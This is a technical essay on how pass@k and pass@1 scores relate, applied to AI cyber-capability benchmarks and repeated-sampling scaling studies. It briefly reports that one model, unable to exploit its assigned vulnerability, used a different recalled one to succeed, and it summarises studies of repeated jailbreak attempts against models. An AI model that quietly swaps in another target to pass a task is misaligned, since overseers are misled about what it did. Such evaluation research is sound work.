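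If both figures are pass@12, GPT-5's pass@1 is between 2.6% and 27%, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's is between 11.2% and 76%. These ranges overlap between 11.2% and 27%, so the 49-point rise in pass@12 does not prove that pass@1 rose. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have needed a pass@12 above 97.7% to rule out a fall in pass@1. It would be ahead from three attempts upward, because with three it would solve at least 30.0% of the challenges and GPT-5 at most 27%.

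Pass@1 could have fallen only if GPT-5 solved the same quarter of the challenges almost every time and, for nearly all the challenges, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a small chance of solving any given one. This is very unlikely, but the two pass@12 scores alone don't rule it out.

#### How OpenAI chose the rollouts

In the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI says it records pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", which can be read in at least three ways. The gpt-oss card, from the same month as the GPT-5 card, describes 16 rollouts and pass@12 without this phrase.

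OpenAI may have run several sets of 16 rollouts, for example with different prompts or tools, and reported the set with the highest score. Each set would give a valid pass@12, but choosing the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the true one. Similarly, many of Anthropic's dangerous-capability tests for Claude Sonnet 4.6 measure whichever training snapshot scored highest, according to the model's *System Card* (2026).

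Alternatively, OpenAI may have picked the best 12 of the 16 rollouts for each challenge. The best 12 include a success whenever any of the 16 succeeded, so the result would be a pass@16. The lower limits for pass@1 would fall from 2.6% to 1.9% for GPT-5 and from 11.2% to 8.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the upper limits would stay the same.

The phrase may also loosely describe the standard unbiased estimator, which averages over every possible choice of 12 of the 16 rollouts. A challenge with one success in 16 then scores 75%, and one with two successes scores 95%, while both would score 100% under the best-12 rule. The choice of rule therefore matters only for challenges that the model rarely solves.

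A label can also be wrong about k. OpenAI's December 2024 card for o1 has a table of biology-related computer tasks with columns headed "pass@10" and a caption that describes a success rate over 10 rollouts. One version of o1 scored 83% on a single task. With 10 rollouts of one task, a pass@10 can only be 0% or 100%, so the 83% must be the success rate per attempt, which is pass@1. A reader who trusted the heading would calculate only a range for pass@1, from 16.2% to 83%.

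#### What changed besides the model

OpenAI revised its set of CTF challenges in July 2025, before it tested either model, so the revision doesn't explain the rise. But the GPT-5 card covers college-level and professional challenges, while the later card covers only professional ones. OpenAI didn't specify in its December statement which level the 27% refers to.

The length of an attempt also changed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can continue a task after it fills its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. OpenAI let it use up to 10 context windows and named its ability to work on long tasks as a main cause of the improvement. An attempt by this model could include much more work than one by a model limited to a single window.

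Irregular, an outside tester, ran both models on 41 of its own challenges, without making full use of the multiple context windows. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 26 and GPT-5 solved 29. Irregular's challenges differ from OpenAI's, so these results don't contradict the rise from 27% to 76%, but they also suggest that much of it depends on the longer attempts.

Irregular's results also give a rough idea of where pass@1 might lie within the range. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's average success rate was between 37% and 43% in each of the three groups of challenges, and it solved 63% of the challenges overall, so it succeeded in roughly 60% to 70% of runs on the challenges it solved at least once. If the same were true of OpenAI's challenges, a pass@12 of 76% would correspond to a pass@1 of around 45% to 50%, far above the lower limit of 11.2%. This is only a guess, because the two sets of challenges may differ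 in difficulty and Irregular may not have used 12 runs per challenge.

#### Why OpenAI reports both kinds of score

OpenAI still used 16 rollouts and pass@12 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In its card for the model, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on the professional challenges and concluded that "peak" CTF performance had not materially changed. "Peak" is appropriate because pass@12 shows what a model can achieve with repeated attempts.

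For CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on real web applications, OpenAI instead reports pass@1, averaged over three rollouts. Its reason is that an attacker who needs many attempts pays more and is easier to detect. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges, so the 3-point gap is about one challenge.

### Sampling error

The calculations so far have treated the published score as the true pass@k, but it is an estimate from a limited number of attempts and can vary considerably by chance. The GPT-5 card has an example from the Cyber Range, OpenAI's set of simulated network attacks. In its original evaluation, the model behind ChatGPT agent failed a scenario called Simple Privilege Escalation in all 16 trials. When OpenAI later ran 30 trials, the model succeeded once. Chance alone could explain the difference, since a model with a success rate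 of 1 in 30 would fail 16 trials in a row 58% of the time.

That single success raises the unbiased estimate of pass@12 for the scenario to 12/30, or 40%, although the estimated success rate per attempt is only 3.3%. The smaller model gpt-5-thinking-mini succeeded twice in 30 trials, which gives a pass@12 of 64.8% and a per-attempt success rate of 6.7%.

Sampling error can put an estimate of pass@1 outside the calculated range. ChatGPT agent failed all 30 trials of the other four scenarios, so its average over the five is 0.67% for pass@1 and 8.0% for pass@12. The sharp lower limit for a pass@12 of 8.0% is 0.69%, slightly more than the measured pass@1. This can happen because the sharp limit applies to true probabilities, and both of these figures are estimates. The simpler limit, P_k/k, equals the measured pass@1 here. Unlike the sharp limit, it always holds for unbiased estimates from the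 same attempts, because the share of selections that contain a success can't exceed k times the share of attempts that succeeded.

Standard error bars can fail to show this problem. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gives confidence intervals for pass@1 from a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the recorded attempts to see how much the score varies. OpenAI warns that these intervals can be too narrow when there are few attempts and the success rate is near 0% or 100%. If a model fails a task on all 16 attempts, every resample contains only failures and the interval has zero width. Yet a model with a success rate as high as 17% would fail all 16 attempts about one time in twenty.

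For scores in the middle, sampling error usually matters less than the width of the range of possible pass@1 values. Suppose o1's 46% came from 12 attempts at each of 50 high-school challenges. The standard error would be at most 7 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the true pass@12 would be about 32% to 60%. Using the bottom of that interval lowers the lower limit for pass@1 from 5.0% to 3.2%, a small change compared with a range that extends up to 46%.

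### Perfect scores on Cybench

Sampling error matters much more when pass@k is near 100%. For a pass@k of 100%, the formula gives a lower limit of 100%, which would mean that the model never fails. But Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a pass@30 of 100% on Cybench and a pass@1 of 90%.

The formula is correct, but the true pass@30 was slightly below 100%. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each challenge on one attempt, its chance of failing a given challenge 30 times in a row is 1 in 10^30. No experiment could distinguish that from a perfect score, but the lower limit on pass@1 depends on the difference. It is 14.2% for a true pass@30 of 99%, 20.6% for 99.9%, and 100% for exactly 100%.

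Real benchmarks can't measure pass@30 that finely. Anthropic left out three of the 40 challenges because of infrastructure problems and lack of time, so each of the remaining 37 was worth 2.7 percentage points. If Sonnet 4.6 had failed all 30 attempts at one challenge, the observed pass@30 would have been 97.3% and the formula would have given a lower limit of 11.3%. A single success on that challenge would have raised the limit to 100%.

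A better approach is to ask which success rates could plausibly produce a perfect score. Suppose all 37 challenges are equally hard. The chance of solving a given challenge at least once in 30 attempts is 1 - q^30, and the chance of doing so on all 37 is:

(1 - q^30)^37

The 95% lower bound is the success rate at which this chance is 5%. That requires 1 - q^30 = 0.922, so q = 0.918 and p = 8.2%. With 35 challenges, the number in some of Anthropic's earlier tests, the bound is 8.0%. A perfect pass@30 score alone therefore doesn't rule out that the model fails more than 90% of its attempts.

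At 95% confidence, a perfect score on 37 challenges with 30 attempts each implies a pass@1 of at least 8.2%, even if the challenges vary in difficulty. For a given pass@1, a perfect score is most likely when all the challenges are equally hard, because harder challenges lower the chance of a perfect score more than easier ones raise it. This follows from Jensen's inequality, since log(1 - (1 - p)^30) is concave in p, the one-attempt success rate on a challenge.

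More attempts make a perfect score less informative. The table shows the lowest pass@1 compatible with solving all 37 challenges, again at 95% confidence.

| Attempts per challenge | Lowest compatible pass@1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.2% |
| 5 | 40.0% |
| 12 | 19.2% |
| 30 | 8.2% |

Anthropic's pass@1 figure is much more useful. If it averages all 30 trials of the 37 challenges, it is based on 1,110 attempts and has a standard error of at most 0.9 points. The 10% of attempts that failed are equivalent to 3.7 challenges, but even with both scores we can't tell how the failures were spread. Sonnet 4.6 could have failed three of its 30 attempts at each challenge, or it could have solved three challenges only once each and nearly always solved the rest.

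#### Which Cybench figures are pass@1

Anthropic's card for Sonnet 4.6 gives Claude Opus 4.6 a pass@1 of 0.93, while the web summary *Cybench* lists 1.00. The 1.00 is probably a pass@30. If so, the summary compares a pass@30 for Opus 4.6 with a pass@1 of 0.89 for Opus 4.5. Readers would see an 11-point improvement, although pass@1 rose by only about 4 points, and might conclude that Opus 4.6 never fails, although it failed roughly one attempt in 14.

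A score from "30 trials" can be an average, a pass@30 or a maximum. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the company ran 30 trials of every test of autonomous research ability and reported the maximum score for most of them. For Sonnet 4.6 on Cybench, Anthropic published both pass@1 and pass@30 and concluded that the benchmark was saturated.

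## GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench: checking the bounds against a published pass@1

When a developer publishes both pass@1 and pass@k, we can calculate a range for pass@1 from pass@k and check whether the published figure falls inside it. OpenAI published both for SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code.

Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* that experts spent over 5,000 hours building the benchmark from scratch, so that no model could have been trained on its programs. The benchmark has 19 programs, averaging about 17,000 lines of code, in five areas: network protocols, file formats, games, malware and firmware. Sixteen of the programs come in 16 versions each, half of them protected against analysis, and the three firmware programs come in two versions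 each, for a total of 262 tasks. Every task has six objectives. In the games, for example, the model must find six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play and submit the moves that trigger them. A task counts as solved only if one attempt meets all six objectives.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states pass@4 scores of 99.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but shows pass@1 only in a chart. OpenAI's launch announcement gives pass@1 as 88.0% for Astra and 55.9% for Sol. Spence and colleagues, two of whom work at OpenAI, report 88.0% and 55.8%. Each model made 1,048 attempts, four per task, so the two figures for Sol differ by one attempt.

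### The range from pass@4

With k = 4, the lower limit for pass@1 is 1 - (1 - P_4)^(1/4) and the upper limit is P_4. For Astra, the fourth root of 0.008 is 0.299, so pass@1 is between 70.1% and 99.2%. For Sol, the fourth root of 0.313 is 0.748, so pass@1 is between 25.2% and 68.7%. Both models' measured pass@1 values are within these limits. The same is true of the three other models that Spence and colleagues ran four times per task at the highest reasoning effort.

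| Model | pass@4 | Range for pass@1 | Measured pass@1 | Equivalent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.2% | 70.1% to 99.2% | 88.0% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.1% | 62.9% to 98.1% | 82.1% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 72.5% | 27.6% to 72.5% | 56.8% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.7% | 25.2% to 68.7% | 55.8% | 1.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 61.8% | 21.4% to 61.8% | 53.9% | 1.2 |

The last column measures how difficulty is spread, as explained below. The OpenAI models also had four attempts per task at ten lower effort settings, and all ten pass@1 values fall inside their ranges too.

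The ranges for Astra and Sol don't overlap, so their pass@4 scores are enough to rank the models on pass@1, but only narrowly. Astra left two tasks unsolved. If it had left three, its lower limit would have been 67.3%, below Sol's upper limit.

Passing this test gives the bounds only limited support, because the data could have contradicted only the sharp lower limit. Pass@1 and pass@4 come from the same attempts, so the measured pass@1 cannot exceed pass@4 or fall below P_4/4, which is 24.8% for Astra and 17.2% for Sol. The sharp lower limit would have failed if the measured pass@1 had been between 24.8% and 70.1% for Astra or between 17.2% and 25.2% for Sol.

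In small groups of tasks, the measured pass@1 can fall below the sharp limit. Spence and colleagues break down the five models' results by program, and in 28 model-program pairs the model solved some but not all of the program's versions at least once. The measured pass@1 is below the limit in 12 of those pairs, by about one percentage point or less in ten of them. The largest gap is Astra's on the game written in Rust, where it solved 15 of 16 versions at least once. The sharp limit for that result is 50%, but only 35.9% of its attempts succeeded.

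Sampling error is enough to explain this. If Astra had a 35.9% chance of solving every version of the game on each attempt, it would on average leave 2.7 versions unsolved after four attempts, but it would leave one or none about 22% of the time. Sampling error also tends to push the lower limit up, because the limit rises faster at higher values of pass@4. A pass@4 that is too high by chance therefore raises the limit more than one that is equally too low reduces it. This effect is small with 262 tasks, but with 16 the sharp limit is only a rough guide.

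### What the position in the range shows

The closer pass@1 is to the lower limit, the more similar the tasks are in difficulty. To put this on a scale, we can ask how many attempts at equally hard tasks would give the same pass@4. Call this number m:

(1 - pass@1)^m = 1 - pass@4

At the lower limit m is 4, and at the upper limit it is 1. Astra fails 12.0% of its attempts and never solved about 0.76% of the tasks. Since 0.120^2.3 is about 0.0076, m is about 2.3 for Astra, which means its four attempts solve the same share of tasks as about 2.3 attempts would if all the tasks were equally hard. For Sol, m is about 1.4.

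Spence and colleagues report how many times Astra succeeded on each task, so we can compare the spread of those counts with the spread we would expect if all the tasks were equally hard.

| Successful attempts out of 4 | Tasks, measured | Tasks expected if p = 88.0% on all |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 191 | 157 |
| 3 | 33 | 86 |
| 2 | 23 | 18 |
| 1 | 13 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | fewer than 0.1 |

Astra had more tasks that it solved on every attempt, and more that it solved once or never, than we would expect if all tasks were equally difficult. But 69 of the 262 tasks had both successes and failures, so its results are also far from the split benchmark.

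For Sol, the breakdown by program shows where the difficulty lies. Averaging the programs in each area gives:

| Area | Tasks | Sol pass@1 | Sol pass@4 | Astra pass@1 | Astra pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network protocols | 64 | 94.1% | 100% | 94.5% | 100% |
| File formats | 64 | 93.8% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Malware | 64 | 20.3% | 48.4% | 88.3% | 100% |
| Games | 64 | 12.5% | 25.0% | 68.4% | 96.9% |
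| Firmware | 6 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100% | 100% |

Sol is almost as reliable as Astra on network protocols and file formats, which make up nearly half the benchmark, so extra attempts can add little there. They add nothing on most of the games, because Sol failed all four attempts at 48 of the 64 game tasks. The six firmware tasks are a real example of the split benchmark. Sol solved five of them in every attempt and the sixth in none, so its pass@1 on them equals its pass@4.

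### The same model under other settings

As with temperature, the range holds only for the settings that produced pass@4. In those runs, the models used their developers' own agent software, with cyber safeguards off and no limit on spending. Spence and colleagues also ran one attempt per task under public conditions. There, they used the same simple agent software for every model, kept safeguards on where available, and set a cap of 500 steps and six hours.

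Under those conditions, Sol solved 31.5% of the tasks that produced a gradable result, compared with 55.8% in the internal test. Astra solved 149 of 181 gradable tasks, or 82.3%. Another 81 tasks produced nothing to grade, mainly because Astra refused them on safety grounds. If we count those as failures, its success rate is 56.9%, below the lower limit of 70.1%. The 82.3% isn't a fair comparison either, because it includes no games, the area where Astra did worst in the internal test.

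When the researchers added one sentence to the prompt explaining how the malware tasks were graded, Claude Opus 5.5's pass@1 across the benchmark rose from 76.3% to 82.1%. Its pass@4 rose only from 96.6% to 98.1%.

### Best whole run or pass@4?

OpenAI describes its pass@4 as the "maximum accuracy achieved by any of the trials". That could mean it took the best of four attempts at each task, which is pass@4, or that it ran the whole benchmark four times and kept the highest overall score.

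Spence and colleagues define pass@4 as the share of tasks solved by at least one attempt. Astra's counts match this definition, since 260 of 262 is 99.2%. Many system cards have no such paper, but the gap between the two published scores would have been enough to work out the definition without one.

The best of several whole runs is usually only a little better than an average one. With 262 tasks that vary independently, the score of a run is roughly normally distributed around pass@1. Measure a run's score in standard deviations from that average, and let φ(x) be the normal density and Φ(x) the chance that one run scores below x. The chance that all four do is Φ(x)^4. The average of the highest score is then:

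integral of x × 4 φ(x) Φ(x)^3 over all x = 1.03

So keeping the best of four runs adds about 1.03 standard deviations on average. For a given pass@1, the variance of one run is largest when all tasks are equally hard, which gives a ceiling:

standard deviation ≤ square root of [pass@1 × (1 - pass@1) / M]

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Largest standard deviation of one run | 2.0 points | 3.1 points |
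| Largest expected gain from the best of four runs | 2.1 points | 3.2 points |
| Reported pass@4 minus pass@1 | 11.2 points | 12.9 points |

The reported gaps are about four or five times too large to be the difference between a model's best whole run and its average run. For Astra, we can get a tighter estimate than the ceiling, because we can estimate from its success counts that the standard deviation of a run is about 1.7 points. We would then expect the best of its four runs to score around 89.7%. If the best run had scored 99.2%, the other three would have had to average 84.2% to bring the mean down to 88.0%, and differences of 15 points between runs of the same model are hard to explain by chance.

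A reader who mistook Sol's 68.7% for the best score from four whole runs would subtract up to 3 points and estimate pass@1 at about 66%, which is ten points too high.

#### Why the 19 programs weaken the argument

The calculation assumes that the tasks vary independently within a run. But the 16 versions of a program are very similar, so something about a run that helps the model with one version might help with all of them. In that case, runs would differ more than the formula allows.

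In the extreme case, all versions of a program succeed or fail together in each run. The benchmark then behaves like one with 19 tasks of unequal weight, and the standard deviation of a run's score could reach about 8 points for Astra and 12 for Sol. The expected gain from taking the best of four runs would be roughly 8 points for Astra and 12.5 for Sol. Sol's gap of 12.9 points would fit reporting the best whole run quite well, and Astra's 11.2 would not be very surprising. With a milder correlation of 0.2 between versions of the same program, the gains in the table would about double, to 4 and 6 points, and the reported gaps would again be too large for the best whole run to explain.

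The results by program rule out the extreme case in which all 16 versions succeed or fail together. In that case, a model's pass@1 on each program could only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, but Astra's was 35.9% on the Rust game, 62.5% on the Go game and 90.6% on the C game. Every attempt also ran in its own isolated container, so there is little reason to expect a strong correlation. Without the breakdown by program, the gap for Sol would have been only suggestive.

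### ExploitBench: bounds for partial credit

ExploitBench needs a different treatment because its score combines partial credit from several attempts. The benchmark has 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploiting each one into 16 capabilities, or "flags". The easiest is reaching the faulty code, and the hardest is making the program run the attacker's own instructions (arbitrary code execution). Once the model demonstrates a capability, its flag stays set for the rest of the attempt, even if a later submission fails to reproduce it.

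OpenAI gave each model five attempts at each vulnerability and counted the flags it demonstrated in any of them. A model that reached a memory leak in one attempt and a controlled write in another got credit for both. If any attempt achieved code execution, the vulnerability scored 16 out of 16. Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%.

The bounds still work if we treat each of the 656 vulnerability-flag pairs as a separate task. We count an attempt as earning a flag if it demonstrates that flag or achieves code execution. OpenAI's score is then the share of the 656 flags that at least one of five attempts earned, which is an ordinary pass@5. Flags within an attempt are strongly related, since a model usually needs the easier ones to get the harder ones. This doesn't affect the bounds, because they require independence between attempts at the same flag, and an average over flags is the same whether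 or not the flags are related.

The fifth root of 0.215 is 0.735, so Sol's average share of flags in a single attempt is between 26.5% (1 − 0.735) and 78.5%. This range is for partial credit, not the share of vulnerabilities Sol exploited. A model that earned 15 of 16 flags on every vulnerability would score 93.8% without ever achieving code execution. Sol's score is therefore consistent with code execution on anywhere from 0 to 32 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

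Astra's score of 100% is easier to interpret. Code execution is one of the 16 flags, so Astra must have achieved it on each of the 41 vulnerabilities at least once in five attempts. By the method used for perfect Cybench scores, its success rate per attempt is at least 41% at 95% confidence. OpenAI warns that the result may be inflated because Astra could have seen some of these vulnerabilities in training. On one task, it failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given, then recalled a different one and used that to achieve code execution. On OpenAI's own set of vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%.

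Lee and Brumley's original results show how a few extra details can narrow the bounds on pass@1. They gave each model three attempts per vulnerability, and Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased Anthropic model, achieved code execution at least once on 18 of 41. That pass@3 of 43.9% puts pass@1 between 17.5% and 43.9%. They also report that the median number of successful attempts across the 18 vulnerabilities was two out of three, and that all three succeeded on one of them. There must therefore have been between 29 and 44 successes in 123 attempts, which puts the measured pass@1 between 23.6% and 35.8%, a range less than half as wide.

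### CyScenarioBench: an average rate is pass@1

CyScenarioBench, one of Irregular's tests, has both pass@1 and pass@k scores, so no conversion is needed. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes private scenarios of multi-stage attacks based on real incidents, in which a model may have to move between computers on a simulated network, deceive simulated employees and recover from its own mistakes. The average success rate is pass@1, and the number of scenarios solved at least once gives pass@k, where k is the number of runs Irregular made.

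| | Average success rate | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 9 of 10 |

Astra solved 50% more scenarios than Sol (nine compared with six), but its pass@1 was more than twice as high because it was also more reliable on the scenarios it could solve. Its average success rate on those nine was about 66%, compared with 45% for Sol on its six.

Irregular doesn't say how many times it ran each scenario, but if every scenario had the same number of runs, k, then k must be at least 7 to produce a score of 59%. The average must be a whole number of successes divided by 10k. With three runs per scenario, the nearest possible averages are 56.7% and 60%. With seven, 41 successes in 70 runs give 58.6%, which rounds to 59%. Sol's 27% is also possible with seven runs, as 19 successes in 70.

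If k was 7, solving 9 of 10 scenarios at least once would imply a pass@1 between 28.0% and 90% for Astra, and solving 6 of 10 would imply 12.3% to 60% for Sol. Both averages fall within these ranges, but the ranges overlap so much that we couldn't have told which model was better at a single attempt without the averages.

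## Thousands of attempts per task: what difficulty distributions look like

With only a few attempts, a task that a model solves once in 500 tries usually looks the same as one it can never solve. For *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 independent samples per problem on several mathematics and programming benchmarks, enough to detect success rates of around 1 in 10,000. Researchers have since used their data to study how success rates vary across a benchmark.

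Brown and colleagues tested models from the open Llama 3, Gemma and Pythia families. The eight Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and are very weak by current standards. On 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model had a pass@1 of 0.27% and a pass@10,000 of 57%. But all eight Pythia models failed every CodeContests programming problem, even in 10,000 attempts.

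The table compares three of the published results with the range for pass@1 that follows from pass@k alone. The last column gives the number of attempts that would produce the same pass@k if all tasks were equally hard, as in the SRE-Bench comparison.

| Model and benchmark | k | pass@k | Range for pass@1 | Measured pass@1 | Equivalent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 10,000 | 57% | 0.008% to 57% | 0.27% | about 310 |
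| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 10,000 | 7.1% | 0.0007% to 7.1% | 0.02% | about 370 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 250 | 56% | 0.3% to 56% | 15.9% | 4.7 |

The first two measured values are about 30 times the lower limit, and the third is nearly 50 times the limit. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, 250 attempts per bug solved no more bugs than five attempts would have if every bug had been equally hard. Most of the extra attempts went to bugs that the model either solved easily or hardly ever solved.

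Success rates were mostly high when a stronger model attempted easier problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a success rate above 75% on 84 of 128 grade-school problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Its rate was between 25% and 75% on 29 problems, between 10% and 25% on ten, and below 10% on five.

Some tasks have low success rates because of faulty grading. One of those five GSM8K problems has a wrong answer in the answer key, and it was the only one where the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never matched the key in 10,000 samples. Brown and colleagues also found that the tests for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems rejected solutions listed as correct. Grading can also accept flawed solutions. On MATH, only the final answer has to match, so some of Pythia's successes may be lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning behind 105 correct GSM8K answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found it valid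 in 96, but this is weak evidence about a model that succeeds once in several hundred attempts.

### Exponential on each problem, a power law on average

Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula fits most of their curves:

-log(P_k) ≈ a × k^(-b)

Here a and b are positive constants fitted to each model and benchmark. When P_k is close to 1, -log(P_k) nearly equals 1 - P_k, the share of problems still unsolved. That share then follows a power law in k, so each tenfold increase in k multiplies it by 10^(-b). The fit was poor in some cases, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of formal proofs.

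Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this power law is puzzling. If one attempt at a problem fails with probability q, all k attempts fail with probability q^k, which falls exponentially with k and so faster than any power law. With a success rate of 1%, the chance that every attempt fails is 90% after 10 attempts, 37% after 100 and 0.004% after 1,000. Schaeffer and colleagues found this exponential fall on each problem in the Pythia data, even though the average over the 128 problems followed a power law.

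The average failure rate on a benchmark can fall as a power law, even though the rate for each task falls exponentially, if the benchmark contains enough very hard tasks. Suppose half of the tasks have a one-attempt success rate of 10%, a quarter have 1%, an eighth have 0.1%, and so on. Ten attempts per task leave 65% of the tasks unsolved, 100 leave 33%, 1,000 leave 16% and 10,000 leave 8%. Each tenfold increase in k solves most of roughly one more group, and the remaining groups together contain half as many tasks. The unsolved share therefore roughly halves each time, which is a power law with b = 0.30.

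Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. Let f(p) be the density of success rates, so that the area under f between two values is the share of tasks with success rates between them. If f(p) is close to A × p^(b-1) when p is near zero, then for large k:

-log(P_k) ≈ A × Γ(b) × k^(-b)

Γ is the gamma function, which gives a constant for any fixed b. They also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law with exponent b requires a density of this form near zero. With b = 1, the density near zero is flat. With b below 1, it rises without limit as p approaches zero. The unsolved share falls more slowly when b is smaller.

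Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give a short derivation. The unsolved share is the average of (1 - p)^k:

1 - P_k = integral of (1 - p)^k f(p) over p from 0 to 1

Let z = pk, the expected number of successes in k attempts. The integral becomes:

(1/k) × integral of (1 - z/k)^k f(z/k) over z from 0 to k

When k is large, (1 - z/k)^k is close to e^(-z) and f(z/k) is close to A × (z/k)^(b-1). This leaves:

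A × k^(-b) × integral of e^(-z) z^(b-1) over z from 0 to infinity

The last integral is the definition of Γ(b). Because of the factor e^(-z), only tasks with at most a few expected successes contribute much, so the tasks still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with success rates around 1/k or lower.

One exception supports this explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues also studied data on repeated attempts to make models comply with 159 harmful prompts. For most models, the success of these attacks followed a power law, but for Llama 3 8B Instruct the share of prompts that had not yet worked fell faster than any power law. Every prompt worked on that model within the sampling budget, so it had no cluster of very hard prompts near p = 0.

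The theorem describes a continuous density, but a real benchmark has a finite number of tasks. With 128 problems, the power law can hold only while several problems are still unsolved. After that, the curve must either fall exponentially, at a rate set by the hardest problem the model can solve, or level off because the model cannot solve the remaining problems at all.

### The beta distribution

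To calculate with a difficulty distribution, researchers usually choose a formula for the density. The most common choice is the beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, α and β:

f(p) = p^(α-1) × (1 - p)^(β-1) / B(α, β)

B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total area 1. The mean, which is pass@1, is α/(α + β). With α = β = 1, every success rate is equally likely. When both parameters are large, the success rates cluster around the mean, as on the even benchmark. When both are close to zero, nearly all success rates are close to 0 or 1, as on the split benchmark.

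The average of q^k is a product of k fractions:

average of q^k = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × ... × (β + k - 1)/(α + β + k - 1)

The first fraction is the chance that the first attempt at a randomly chosen task fails. The second is the chance that the next attempt fails given that the first did, and so on. The fractions increase because each failure makes it more likely that the task is hard.

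For example, α = 0.5 and β = 1.5 give a pass@1 of 25%. The first four fractions are 0.75, 0.833, 0.875 and 0.9, and their product is 0.492, so pass@4 is 50.8%. If all tasks had the same 25% success rate, every fraction would be 0.75 and pass@4 would be 68.4%.

Near p = 0, the beta density is proportional to p^(α-1), so the unsolved share falls as a power law, k^(-α), for large k. In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) fitted beta distributions to the curves of Brown and colleagues and found exponents around 0.35. At that value, halving the unsolved share takes about seven times as many attempts. Levi also multiplied the formula by a ceiling below 100%, because a beta distribution on its own implies that the model would eventually solve every task.

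Meir and colleagues describe exponents below 1 as the common case. They show that with such an exponent, a model that keeps trying each task until it succeeds needs an infinite number of attempts per task on average, because a few nearly impossible tasks use up the budget. They prove that giving each unsolved task one attempt in turn is more efficient.

### Predicting large k from a small sample

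Schaeffer and colleagues used fitted distributions to predict the exponent of the power law from fewer samples. On simulated data, their method's relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a straight line to the pass@k curve on logarithmic axes. A beta distribution covers the whole interval from 0 to 1, but in most of their data the highest success rate on any problem was far below 1, often around 0.01 or 0.1. They therefore needed a third parameter, a maximum success rate θ. The resulting scaled beta distribution multiplies every value by θ, so that success rates lie between 0 and θ.

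Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), several of whom also contributed to the earlier paper, criticize this method in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. Schaeffer's team estimated θ from the highest observed success rate, using a correction that was designed for uniform distributions and has no clear justification for a scaled beta. They then sorted the observed rates into bins before fitting α and β. Kazdan and colleagues argue that the bins were too wide near zero, so the fit put too much weight on very hard problems and underestimated pass@k.

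They also found that the scale parameter did not improve predictions, even with a better way to estimate it. A likely reason is that an ordinary beta distribution can already concentrate on small values. With α = 0.35 and β = 100, the mean success rate is 0.35%, and fewer than one task in 100,000 has a rate above 10%.

#### Fitting the success counts

Kazdan and colleagues fit the distribution directly to the number of successes on each problem. If a problem's success rate comes from a beta distribution and a model makes n attempts at it, the chance of exactly c successes is:

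C(n, c) × B(α + c, β + n - c) / B(α, β)

This is the beta-binomial distribution. The method multiplies these chances over all the problems and picks the α and β that maximize the product. A problem with no successes needs no special treatment, because its term is the average of q^n.

At least two attempts per problem are needed to estimate how success rates vary. With one attempt each, the formula depends only on α/(α + β), so the data determine only pass@1.

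The second change is in how the method allocates attempts. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the problem with the fewest attempts. Until the model has solved every problem at least once, this gives each unsolved problem one attempt in turn. The method therefore uses fewer attempts on problems that the model solves easily, which have almost no effect on pass@k when k is large.

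#### How accurate the predictions were

For the test, Kazdan and colleagues used existing data with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems per benchmark. The benchmarks included MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They gave each method a small part of the data, had it predict pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000, and compared the predictions with values computed from all 10,000 attempts per problem. In the main comparison, each method had 10,000 attempts in total. For 128 problems that is about 78 attempts each, less than 1% of the full data. (The description of the set-up gives smaller budgets, from 10 to 1,000.)

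The beta-binomial method was closest to the full-data values across models and benchmarks, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. The binned method consistently underestimated pass@k at large k. Regression did worst. It often predicted scores above 100% because the version tested treats pass@k itself as a power of k, whereas the formula of Brown and colleagues cannot exceed 100% at any k.

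Kazdan and colleagues also object to both versions because ordinary regression assumes independent errors with equal variance, while the estimates of pass@k at different k come from the same samples and vary in precision. Their other objection is that a small sampling budget covers only small k, where the curve may not yet have reached its final power law.

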